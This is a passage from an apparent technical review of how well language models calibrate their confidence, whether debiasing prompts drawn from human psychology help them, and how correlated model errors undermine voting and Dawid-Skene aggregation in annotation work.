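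To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the researchers took the true chance from official mortality tables. The models' estimates were too high for the 1-year margin (34%, against a true chance of 10%) and too low for the 20-year margin (80%, against 92%).

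Reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than chat models did. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, hardly changed its confidence as the task got harder. Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, since about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of drawing on the mortality tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs, and its confidence was typically within about 4 percentage points of the truth.

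ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models with a person on the same 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenarios and the wording of books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. On those, models tended to state 25%, the chance of a blind guess among four options, even though they guessed right more often than that.

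The human volunteer answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best-scoring models, but their Brier scores were almost equal (0.105 and 0.103). The volunteer must have had a better sense of which answers were wrong. But this was one person, who had internet access and a minute per question, and presumably knew when a search had found the answer.

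Newer models still differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so recalibration could do little to show which ones were wrong.

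### Future events and factual answers

Users cannot rely on the type of question to choose a correction, because several models don't fit the pattern of hedging about the future and being overconfident about facts. Alur and colleagues improved o3's hedged forecasts by stretching them, but o3 also hedged on the LSAT puzzles, where it was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 82%. Stretching by √3 would turn a stated 82% into 93%, so the same correction would have helped there too. Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident in Dai and colleagues' forecasting tests but underconfident on SAT reading.

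Models can also be very overconfident about what they will be able to do when the task is hard enough. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas answering 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. The estimates were still somewhat informative, since the model tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it went on to resolve.

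To predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident, it is more useful to know how hard the questions are for that model than whether they concern facts or the future. The LSAT puzzles were easy for o3 and very hard for GPT-4o, which got 36% right. Models can also differ in confidence when the questions are about equally hard for them. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false trivia questions, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 85% of the time, but o3's average confidence was 83% and Gemini's was 99%.

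Now suppose a user subtracts 9 percentage points from every stated confidence, because that was the average overconfidence in Michael and colleagues' study. For a flat discount d, the change in the Brier score is

d² − 2d × (average confidence − accuracy)

The discount helps only if the average overconfidence is more than half of d, which here means more than 4.5 points. Applied to the study's own figures, it gives these results:

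| Model and test | Average confidence | Accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, LSAT puzzles | 85.6% | 36.0% | −0.081 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LSAT puzzles | 71.4% | 45.3% | −0.039 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, BoolQ | 99.4% | 84.9% | −0.018 |
| o3, BoolQ | 82.6% | 86.1% | +0.014 |
| o3, LSAT puzzles | 81.5% | 96.5% | +0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SAT reading | 82.6% | 98.8% | +0.037 |

A negative change is an improvement. The same discount hurts Claude Sonnet 4's results on SAT reading almost as much as it helps them on the LSAT puzzles. The LSAT figures come from only 86 questions, but most of these gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

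A discount can also be wrong for only part of the confidence scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an average gap of 12 percentage points between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy, but a gap of under 1 point at its highest confidence level. Lowering every confidence figure would have made the most reliable ones less accurate.

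### Ranges on Fermi questions

The correction designed for people's numerical ranges also works on models because both err in the same direction. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models for ranges on 500 Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time and its 99% ranges 64%, so asking for more certainty made almost no difference.

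The researchers corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. On questions with known answers, they measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range, in powers of ten. They then calculated how far the ranges had to extend to include 99% of these answers, and extended every new range by that much at both ends. The corrected ranges contained the answer about as often as they should, and a score that penalizes both width and misses fell by 54%. The method guarantees the right coverage on average, provided the new questions resemble the old ones.

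Building ranges from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities gave a smaller error than asking the model for a range. The 90% ranges built this way contained the answer 85% of the time, and the 99% ranges contained it 90% of the time. The method needed no labelled questions, but at the 90% level its ranges had a worse combined penalty than the original ranges.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only some of the plausible values each time it answers. If so, a user could ask the same question repeatedly and form a range from a value near the lowest lower bound to one near the highest upper bound. This would recover the model's full range of belief, but it helps only if that range is centred near the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič found repeated errors on the same 500 questions, which gives reason to doubt that it is.

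### Why a fitted curve fails on another subject or model

A recalibration curve depends on both how often the model is right overall and how it expresses confidence. Suppose that on every test, a stated 80% is twice as common among a model's right answers as among its wrong ones. On a test where the model gets 95% right, the odds of a right answer are 19 to 1. A stated 80% doubles them to 38 to 1, so these answers are right 97% of the time. On a test where the model gets 45% right, the same calculation gives 62%.

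The model behaves the same way on both tests, yet it looks underconfident on the easy one and overconfident on the hard one. A curve fitted on the easy test would raise 80% to 97% on the hard test, when it should lower it to 62%. The two tests differ by a constant in log odds, so a new offset would fix the curve. Temperature scaling can't provide one because it is Platt scaling without the offset. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling raised the calibration error by up to 0.19.

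Ma and colleagues tested directly whether corrections fitted on one dataset or model work on another, using five open models of up to 8 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics questions. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both greatly reduced calibration error on the kind of questions used to fit them. Transfer across datasets and models was often asymmetric, so a curve fitted on one could work on another even when the reverse failed. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset, and proposes adjusting the model itself during training so that one temperature can work for many tasks.

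Successive versions of a model can differ just as much. Michael and colleagues showed models ready-made answers, told each model that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Claude Sonnet 3.7's estimates averaged 60% and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 96%, but only 52% of the answers were correct. A flat discount fitted to one version would be off by about 36 points for the other, leaving Sonnet 4 overconfident or making Sonnet 3.7 underconfident.

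A curve fitted at one reasoning setting may need checking at another. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. On these questions, moving o3-mini from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its calibration error by 7 percentage points, compared with 2 for Claude. Since every answer was wrong, the models had become more confident in their mistakes.

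There is some evidence on the other side. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) argues that calibrated confidence reflects a model's general grasp of the data rather than its training examples alone, and that it makes different models' confidence comparable. Recalibration with a rising curve keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so a user can still check the least certain ones first even if the percentages are wrong. For example, in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), softening the probabilities improved the calibration of Gemma-31B and had less effect on Qwen2.5-72B, while neither model became noticeably better or worse at separating true causal links from false ones.

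People also have trouble applying calibration training to new tasks. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to state better-calibrated probabilities, the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

### The cost of refitting

The practical response is to fit a new curve whenever the model or subject changes. Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labelled examples. That is enough to catch a 44-point error like Claude Sonnet 4's on the ready-made answers. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, however, 50 cases measure average overconfidence only to within about 11 points either way, so they can't reliably distinguish 9 points of overconfidence from none. Getting within 5 points takes about 250 cases.

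Testing a few hundred cases takes little work when a program can mark the answers against a key, but more when an expert has to judge each one. For open conjectures like those in Khaitan and colleagues' study, each new case requires running the model on an unsolved problem and checking its proof.

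## Prompt experiments: instructions that warn a model against bias

A debiasing prompt is meant to prevent a judge's error, whereas recalibration changes the judge's number afterward. Such a prompt is only a sentence or two long, and psychologists have spent decades finding out which instructions help people.

Warnings alone do little to reduce bias in people. Lord, Lepper and Preston found that asking people to consider the opposite worked better than telling them to be fair. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which anchoring, the pull of an initial and often irrelevant number on a later estimate, persisted even when experimenters warned people about it.

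Instructions work better when they make people think of something they had left out. In a premortem, people imagine that a decision has turned out badly and explain why. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, groups premortems with other ways of asking people why they might be mistaken. In an experiment Hills describes, by the psychologists Herzog and Hertwig, participants answered a factual question, considered how their answer might be wrong, and answered again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy roughly ten times as much as combining two answers without that step. The benefit applied to the combined answer, not to the second answer alone.

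People tend to neglect base rates, meaning how common something is, once they have a description of a particular case. They do this less when the numbers are given as frequencies, such as 10 patients in every 1,000. Forecasters learn to start from how often similar events have happened and then adjust for the case at hand.

A language model's training data may well include the relevant counter-arguments and base rates, but experiments are needed to show whether an instruction makes the model use them.

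### Thirty-eight prompts on the same questions

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench and resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability. The other 37 each added one idea from research on language models, forecasting or human judgment. The researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with the control prompt's score for the same model and question.

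Three of the prompts warned the model against a bias. The warning against overconfidence changed the Brier score by 0.000, the one against anchoring by 0.001, and the one against round numbers by 0.011, where a positive change means a worse score. None of these changes was significant after the researchers allowed for the number of prompts. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.011 either way, so small effects could have gone unnoticed, such as the 0.0049 improvement from the correction in Alur and colleagues' finished system.

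Two of the prompts clearly made the forecasts less accurate. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster starts from a prior probability and updates it on the evidence, worsened the score by 0.030, and a prompt called propose-evaluate-select worsened it by 0.033. The four models' average scores across all prompts were between 0.208 and 0.227, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so losses of this size remove most of the models' advantage over always answering 50%.

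Base-rate prompts had some of the best results. Asking the model to first give the historical frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011, and asking it to judge in terms of frequencies improved the score by 0.014. Neither gain was significant in the main analysis. The published table appears to adjust for multiple testing twice, which gives the second prompt a p-value of 0.774. A single adjustment gives 0.128, which is still weak evidence.

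In a simpler analysis, also planned in advance, both base-rate prompts did significantly better than the control. But that analysis treats nearly 400 forecasts per prompt as independent, although they cover only 100 questions and different models tend to make the same errors. The base-rate prompts may well help a little, but this study doesn't establish that.

Part of the gain from the two base-rate prompts may also have come from a general shift towards "no". They lowered the average forecast from 45.3% in the control to about 43%. If 35% of the events happened, for example, subtracting 2.5 percentage points from every control forecast would improve the score by about 0.0045, without a new prompt or any better sense of which events were likely.

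### Boldness and accuracy

The harmful prompts moved forecasts further from 50%. The average distance was 13.4 percentage points for control forecasts and 19.9 points for those made with the Bayesian prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step, also moved forecasts further from 50%, but it seemed to improve them.

A forecast at distance d from 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 + d² − d if it is on the right side and 0.25 + d² + d if it is on the wrong side. The d² term worsens the score on either side, while the d term improves it on the right side and worsens it on the wrong side. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate both terms for each prompt.

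| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Added cost of boldness | Added reward for direction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | 0.027 | 0.002 | +0.025 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | 17.5 | 0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |
| Chain of thought | 17.2 | 0.017 | 0.033 | −0.016 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 | 0.012 | 0.028 | −0.016 |
| Frequency-based reasoning | 15.2 | 0.010 | 0.029 | −0.019 |
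| Warning: round numbers | 14.1 | −0.003 | −0.010 | +0.007 |
| Warning: overconfidence | 13.7 | −0.002 | 0.002 | −0.004 |
| Warning: anchoring | 11.9 | −0.003 | 0.002 | −0.005 |

The last column gives raw differences, which are about 0.005 lower than the main analysis's estimates for nearly every prompt.

The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts 6.5 points further from 50% on average, but the movements in the right and wrong directions nearly cancelled out, so the forecasts became bolder with almost no added information. Douven's near-chance forecasts had the same problem, but here an instruction caused it. Propose-evaluate-select moved forecasts in the wrong direction more than in the right one. With chain of thought, most of the added distance from 50% was in the right direction.

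The overconfidence warning had very little to correct. Judging by the models' average scores, the control forecasts scored about 0.22, and moving them all about a tenth of the way towards 50%, the best possible amount, would have improved that score by only about 0.0003. A model that followed the warning perfectly could hardly have gained unless it also knew which forecasts were too extreme. The warning might have been useful after the Bayesian prompt, when moving the forecasts halfway to 50% would have recovered about half of the loss.

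### Longer prompts, including one by superforecasters

People who build forecasting systems usually write long prompts that combine several ideas, so Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 such prompts in a second study. They kept the same 100 questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the ideas that had looked best in the first study, some came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators, and others came from earlier forecasting research.

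None of the 18 prompts significantly improved the forecasts. The best one combined all the promising ideas from human psychology, including base rates, pros and cons and a premortem, and had an estimated gain of 0.009. Base rates and chain of thought had each seemed to gain 0.011 alone, but combining them produced no gain. The researchers had picked these techniques because they succeeded on the same questions, so the second study should have overstated their benefit. The gains mostly shrank instead, which suggests that luck contributed to the first study's results.

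Only one prompt, written by superforecasters, had a significant effect, and it worsened the score by 0.023. It asks the model to restate the question as a claim, give odds, invent two or three related claims, estimate new odds assuming each is true, and then settle on a final figure. An experienced forecaster has knowledge to draw on at each step, but a model can complete every step without adding any information to its odds.

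These models date from 2024 and had no access to news articles. Later evidence from better-equipped systems is similar, though less controlled. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce o3's hedging. Among Metaculus' bots, the link between calculating base rates and scoring well nearly disappeared within a season.

### Rational, human-like and other answers

Forecasting scores show whether a prompt helped, but not which bias, if any, it removed. Classic psychology experiments are more specific because researchers know both the rational answer and the usual human mistake.

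In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 such questions to 12 models, 100 times each. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the typical human error) or other. In one question, people receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. Most take the sure gain. In a second version, they receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000, and most gamble. Yet both versions offer the same choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

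Taking the certain option both times counts as rational, and switching as people do counts as human-like. Gambling both times counts as "other", although it is as consistent as the rational answer. Without the "other" category, any departure from the rational answer would look like a human bias, and a correction designed for people would seem to apply.

The largest recent models mostly lacked the human bias on the ten questions about beliefs, such as those on base rates and small samples. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mainly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. But the same models gave mainly human-like answers to three to five of the six questions about preferences, such as those on attitudes to risk. Larger and newer models were more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences.

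Model size also mattered in a forecasting task. Bini and colleagues showed models charts of a random series and asked for the next values. People overestimate how much recent values will persist, and so did the smaller models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The larger models' forecasts of the next value were close to correct. A correction for this error would help Gemini 1.5 Flash but would harm forecasts if a user kept it after switching to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

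Telling the larger models more about how the series worked made their forecasts worse and more like people's. The same information had made no difference to human participants in the original experiment.

### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues then tried to correct the biases. The simplest prompt told the model to answer as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised rational answers by 4.3% on preferences and 3.3% on beliefs, though the effect on beliefs was only marginally significant. Telling models to answer as ordinary retail investors lowered rational answers on preferences by 3.9%.

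A more detailed prompt, which added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, had no benefit. Another added a summary of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people depart from expected utility, and told the model to avoid the mistakes it described. With this prompt, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%. The researchers tested these two prompts on only three questions, all about prospect theory, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other biases.

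Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information may get in the way. Another explanation is that the model copies the described behaviour and ignores the label "mistake". Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this with loss aversion, the tendency to weight losses more heavily than equal gains. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains when given nothing to read. The figure rose to 1.79 when the model was given the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion in people, although the review describes the tendency as a bias. It was 1.04 with a paper that found hardly any loss aversion. Qwen 2.5 72B changed much less, with figures of 1.17 and 1.05 for the same two papers.

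The prompt in that experiment instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the copying may have come from following that instruction. A separate experiment avoided this problem. Its prompts described an invented study in which people were either loss-averse or keen to gamble, and the models' choices shifted toward whichever preference the study reported. The shift was about as large when the study had 43 participants as when it had 10,583. A person trying to learn from the evidence would have given the small study less weight.

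Warning a person about loss aversion is unlikely to teach them the bias. A warning to a model, however, adds a description of the error to the text from which the model generates its answer. A safer prompt would probably describe the right procedure without mentioning the typical mistake, though the four-step procedure shows that this may not help either.

### What the CogBias figures compare

Huang, Zhang and colleagues report that debiasing prompts backfire on judgment tasks but work very well against option-order bias. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on questions that contained a bias trigger, with and without an added instruction. On judgment tasks, accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points when the instruction told the models to think carefully and use only objective facts.

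In the judgment tasks, however, an answer counts as "accurate" only if it matches the one the model gave without the trigger or the instruction. Suppose a model puts a project's chance of success at 60%, and a trigger raises this to 80%. If the instruction then lowers it to 50%, the answer is closer to the original but still counts as wrong. The original answer may not be right, either. In one example, the trigger is news that another company succeeded with a similar product, which is a reason to be somewhat more optimistic.

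The largest drops are therefore hard to interpret. For the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell winning shares and keep losing ones, 82.4% of answers matched the original without the instruction and 62.8% with it. The trigger alone had changed few answers, so the instruction had little bias to remove and mainly introduced new differences. For framing, where equivalent descriptions lead to different choices, matches rose from 17.7% to 24.3%. The 4.4-point fall shows that the instruction made answers less stable across the two versions of a question, not that the models became more biased.

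It is also unclear whether the instruction reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option. In opinion questions, they chose it about 78% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance. The measure of independence from position improved by 40.5 points with the instruction, but the instructed version also shuffled the options. If a model always chooses "get better", and that option comes first in the original order, shuffling three options will cut its first-option choices to a third even if the instruction has no effect. Shuffling is a good correction because it stops the order from favouring any one answer on average, whether or not the model understands a warning.

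An instruction to say "Unknown" if unsure raised the model's accuracy by 5.9 points on questions about social stereotypes. The correct answer to these questions was that the text didn't contain enough information. This is a real improvement on ambiguous questions, but a model could achieve it by saying "Unknown" more often, including when the text does give the answer.

### Prompts that improved the answers

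The more promising methods have the model reconsider a specific answer. Hills waited for the model to respond and then asked, "Could you be wrong?" In one test, GPT-4o had to assign words to either Sara or John. It gave the words about home and family to Sara and those about careers to John. After the follow-up question, it identified the gender stereotype and offered to redo the list.

In another test, GPT-4o confidently answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented. When asked if it could be wrong, it replied that the disease appeared to be fictional. When asked about "too much choice", the idea that having many options makes people less likely to choose or less satisfied, it gave the popular account. After the same follow-up question, it described the conflicting evidence, including problems with replication. Hills got similar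 results across more than ten runs of each case, and comparable results with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

The question brought out knowledge missing from the first answers, which is how considering the opposite is supposed to work in people. But all three demonstrations began with a faulty or incomplete answer. A useful check must also leave good answers unchanged, and a model that replies "Yes, I could be wrong" to everything gives the user no way to tell good answers from faulty ones. Revision may also achieve little when the model repeats its error, as it did with the numerical estimates in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study.

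*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that methods for reducing human bias can transfer to models. It adapts a training programme that had reduced people's implicit racial bias over time, turning its five practices into three-step procedures. To replace a stereotype, for example, the model must recognize it, explain why it may be inaccurate, and write a fairer alternative. Other procedures tell the model to imagine someone who doesn't fit the stereotype or to take the viewpoint of the person concerned.

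The researchers delivered these procedures in three ways: as examples in the prompt, as extra training, and as instructions for revising an answer the model had already given. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B on five bias benchmarks and compared the results with eleven existing methods. Guided revision alone and guided revision combined with training had the two best average ranks on every model. Scores on reasoning tests held up, whereas some of the existing methods reduced bias but made reasoning much worse. Training on gender bias also reduced other kinds of bias, such as those about religion or age, by up to 14.8%.

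All five practices worked about equally well, so the steps they share, finding the assumption and rewriting the answer, may matter more than the psychological details. Raj and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the models now process social information differently or have become better at producing answers that suit the benchmarks.

Stereotypes are also easier to correct than forecasts. On these benchmarks, the right direction for a correction is known in advance, because the model should stop favouring one group over another. A forecaster told to avoid overconfidence doesn't know which forecasts to change, or whether any need changing.

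Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o decide on all the lotteries at once. This is a form of joint evaluation, in which psychologists reduce some biases by having people consider a set of similar choices together. The description of human behaviour then affected GPT-4o's choices only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so that copying people lost no money on average. The researchers report this only briefly and for one model, but it is encouraging because the method lets the model compare the options without telling it anything about the bias.

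### When the bias is there to correct

Models show anchoring, one of the best-studied human biases, on some questions and not on others. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first had to say whether the answer was above or below a given number, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway. In the other 40, the model was given an irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine, before a question such as how much a pelican weighs.

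Huang, Bie and colleagues found that conventional ways of reducing anchoring couldn't eliminate it, though reasoning reduced it somewhat. The share of questions with clear anchoring ranged from about 61% for a very small Qwen model to 22% for Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode. When the numbers were irrelevant, the larger model showed the effect on only 5% of questions.

Model confidence helps to explain the differences. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that anchors affected Llama and Qwen models less when the models were more confident, whether or not they were right. High anchors had more effect than low ones, and post-training changed how strongly confidence protected against anchoring.

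A warning against anchoring can help mainly when the model is unsure. If the model is confidently wrong, the anchor has little effect and the warning doesn't correct the error. Even when the model is unsure, moving towards a number in the question can be sensible if the person asking may know something, but not if the number is random. The forecasting questions in Schoenegger and colleagues' study weren't designed to contain an anchor, which may be why the warning changed nothing.

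### Three ways a debiasing prompt can fail

If a model doesn't have the bias, an instruction warning against it has nothing to remove, and any change it makes is as likely to hurt as to help. This was true of most of the belief questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nearly true of the overconfidence warning in the forecasting study.

The model uses the vocabulary of careful reasoning without carrying out the instruction, and its judgment stays the same or changes arbitrarily. The Bayesian prompt fits this description, since it made forecasts much bolder but hardly more informative. In Bini and colleagues' study, models told to be rational reported analytical thinking 11.4% more often on preference questions but gave rational answers only 4.3% more often.

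Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal activity, and the classifiers could tell prompts with the debiasing instruction from prompts without it more than 99% of the time. They succeeded even in the earliest layers, where a model has barely begun to process meaning, so the researchers concluded that the classifiers were detecting the words of the instruction rather than a change in bias.

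**The answer overshoots.** The model follows the instruction too far and makes the opposite error. There is less evidence for this, because few experiments measure the direction of the error. It is most likely with a model that already leans toward the opposite error, as OLMo did on the certainty effect in Itzhak and colleagues' tests.

A tester can tell these failures apart by asking each question with only the trigger, only the warning, both, and neither. The answers below are invented estimates of a project's chance of success, and the trigger may raise these estimates.

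| Result | Plain question | Trigger only | Warning only | Trigger and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning works | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Bias absent | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Warning imitated | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Answer overshoots | 60% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Bias removed, but all answers shift | 60% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The CogBias accuracy measure compares the last column with the first, so it would count every row except the top one as a failure. The "warning only" column distinguishes an overshoot from a general shift. In the bottom row, the trigger no longer has any effect, but a constant error of ten points remains. An offset could correct it if 60% was right to begin with.

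## Annotation studies: voting, agreement and confidence filters

Researchers who study large collections of text need labels, such as whether a post is hostile or what topic a speech covers. They used to pay people for this work and now often use language models. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison in which ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks), at a thirtieth of the cost. Many researchers still check the models' labels with methods developed for human annotators.

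The simplest method is to have several people label each item and take the majority label. Suppose three annotators each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%.

Researchers also measure how often annotators agree. Krippendorff's alpha, a common statistic, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Careless people who work separately rarely make the same mistakes, so high agreement among people working separately is a sign of good labels.

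Both methods fail when two of the three annotators are copies of one model. Suppose the copies always give the same answer and are 80% accurate, and the third annotator is an expert who is 90% accurate. The copies outvote the expert whenever they differ, so the majority is right on only 80% of items. If all three made independent mistakes, it would be right on 92.8%. Yet the copies raise measured agreement. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, alpha is 0.65 with the copies and 0.44 with independent annotators.

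### Where Dawid-Skene assumes independence

A plain vote gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model that estimates each annotator's accuracy without gold labels. It usually starts from the majority labels and repeats two steps. It compares each annotator's labels with the current best guesses to estimate how often that annotator confuses one label with another, and then uses these error rates to update the guesses. If three annotators give an item the labels a, b and c, the probability that its true label is k is proportional to

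π(k) × C₁(k, a) × C₂(k, b) × C₃(k, c)

Here π(k) is the share of items whose true label is k, and C₁(k, a) is the probability that the first annotator answers a when the true label is k. Multiplying the three C terms is correct only if the annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label, so that one annotator's mistake doesn't change the probability that the others make it too.

With the two copies and the expert, the majority labels are the copies' labels, so the copies appear 100% accurate. The expert matches them on 74% of items (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong), so the expert appears 74% accurate. The update leaves every label unchanged, and the procedure stops. More items would not help, because independent annotators could agree on every item only if they never made mistakes.

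Even knowing the true accuracies would not fix this. Suppose both copies of the model, each 80% accurate, say "yes" and the expert, who is 90% accurate, says "no". Each copy multiplies the odds of "yes" by 4 and the expert divides them by 9, so the formula gives odds of 16 to 9 for "yes", or 64%. Counting the model only once gives 4 to 9, or 31%, so the expert is probably right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three annotators in which assuming independence makes the wrong label nearly certain, even when each annotator's accuracy is correct.

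Human annotators also violate the assumption, since a hard item misleads many of them. A related model, GLAD, therefore estimates the difficulty of each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene or GLAD for model labels when the models often disagree or seem to have individual biases. That is sensible for a bias confined to one model, but neither method can detect a bias that most of the models share. Gold labels can give the procedure a better starting point than a majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 gold labels this way to combine two model classifiers.

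### Voting compared with the best model

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged how one sentence relates to another, and in AlphaNLI, they judged which of two hypotheses is more plausible. The gold label for each item in these three tasks was the majority label from 100 people. In RewardBench, the models judged which of two chatbot answers is better.

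| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene improved on the plain vote only for AlphaNLI, and neither method clearly beat the best model on any task. This fits the results of Manrique and colleagues on Colombian law and the shared wrong answers that Kim and colleagues measured. But a researcher needs gold labels to identify the best model. The average model was right on only 67.5% of the MNLI items, so voting was better than picking a model at random.

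Item difficulty explains little of the lost accuracy. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, and found that difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the actual and independent votes on MNLI. Estimating item difficulty, as GLAD does, would therefore probably not recover much of the lost accuracy.

Agreement among the models predicted correctness. When all nine gave the same label on MNLI, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. But if the models' mistakes had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous labels would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%. Kohli estimated that the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on the three tasks with human labels, while ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. This comparison favours people because it uses human labels as the target, as Li, Yu and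 Li's does.

Modelling the errors that models share can make voting more accurate. Balasubramanian and colleagues had six models judge whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. Dawid-Skene-style weighted voting was right on 82%, 72% and 61% of items, 1 to 3 points better than plain voting. A method that also estimated how the models' votes depended on one another was right on 90%, 79% and 68%. It used no gold labels, but needed 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items to estimate this dependence.

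This method lets the models' tendency to agree depend on the true label. If models usually agree on toxic comments but split on harmless ones, their agreement is itself evidence of toxicity. Dawid-Skene does not use this evidence.

Kohli argued that no weighting can recover information the models don't have. In that study, correlation-based weights closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so both results may hold. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not report the accuracy of their best single model, so it is unclear whether their method would beat it.

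### Where human quality control works

Voting works well when most of the models are accurate. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had eleven small and medium-sized models label 1,000 texts from each of four standard collections. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of each class's items that a labeller finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right, and has a maximum of 1.

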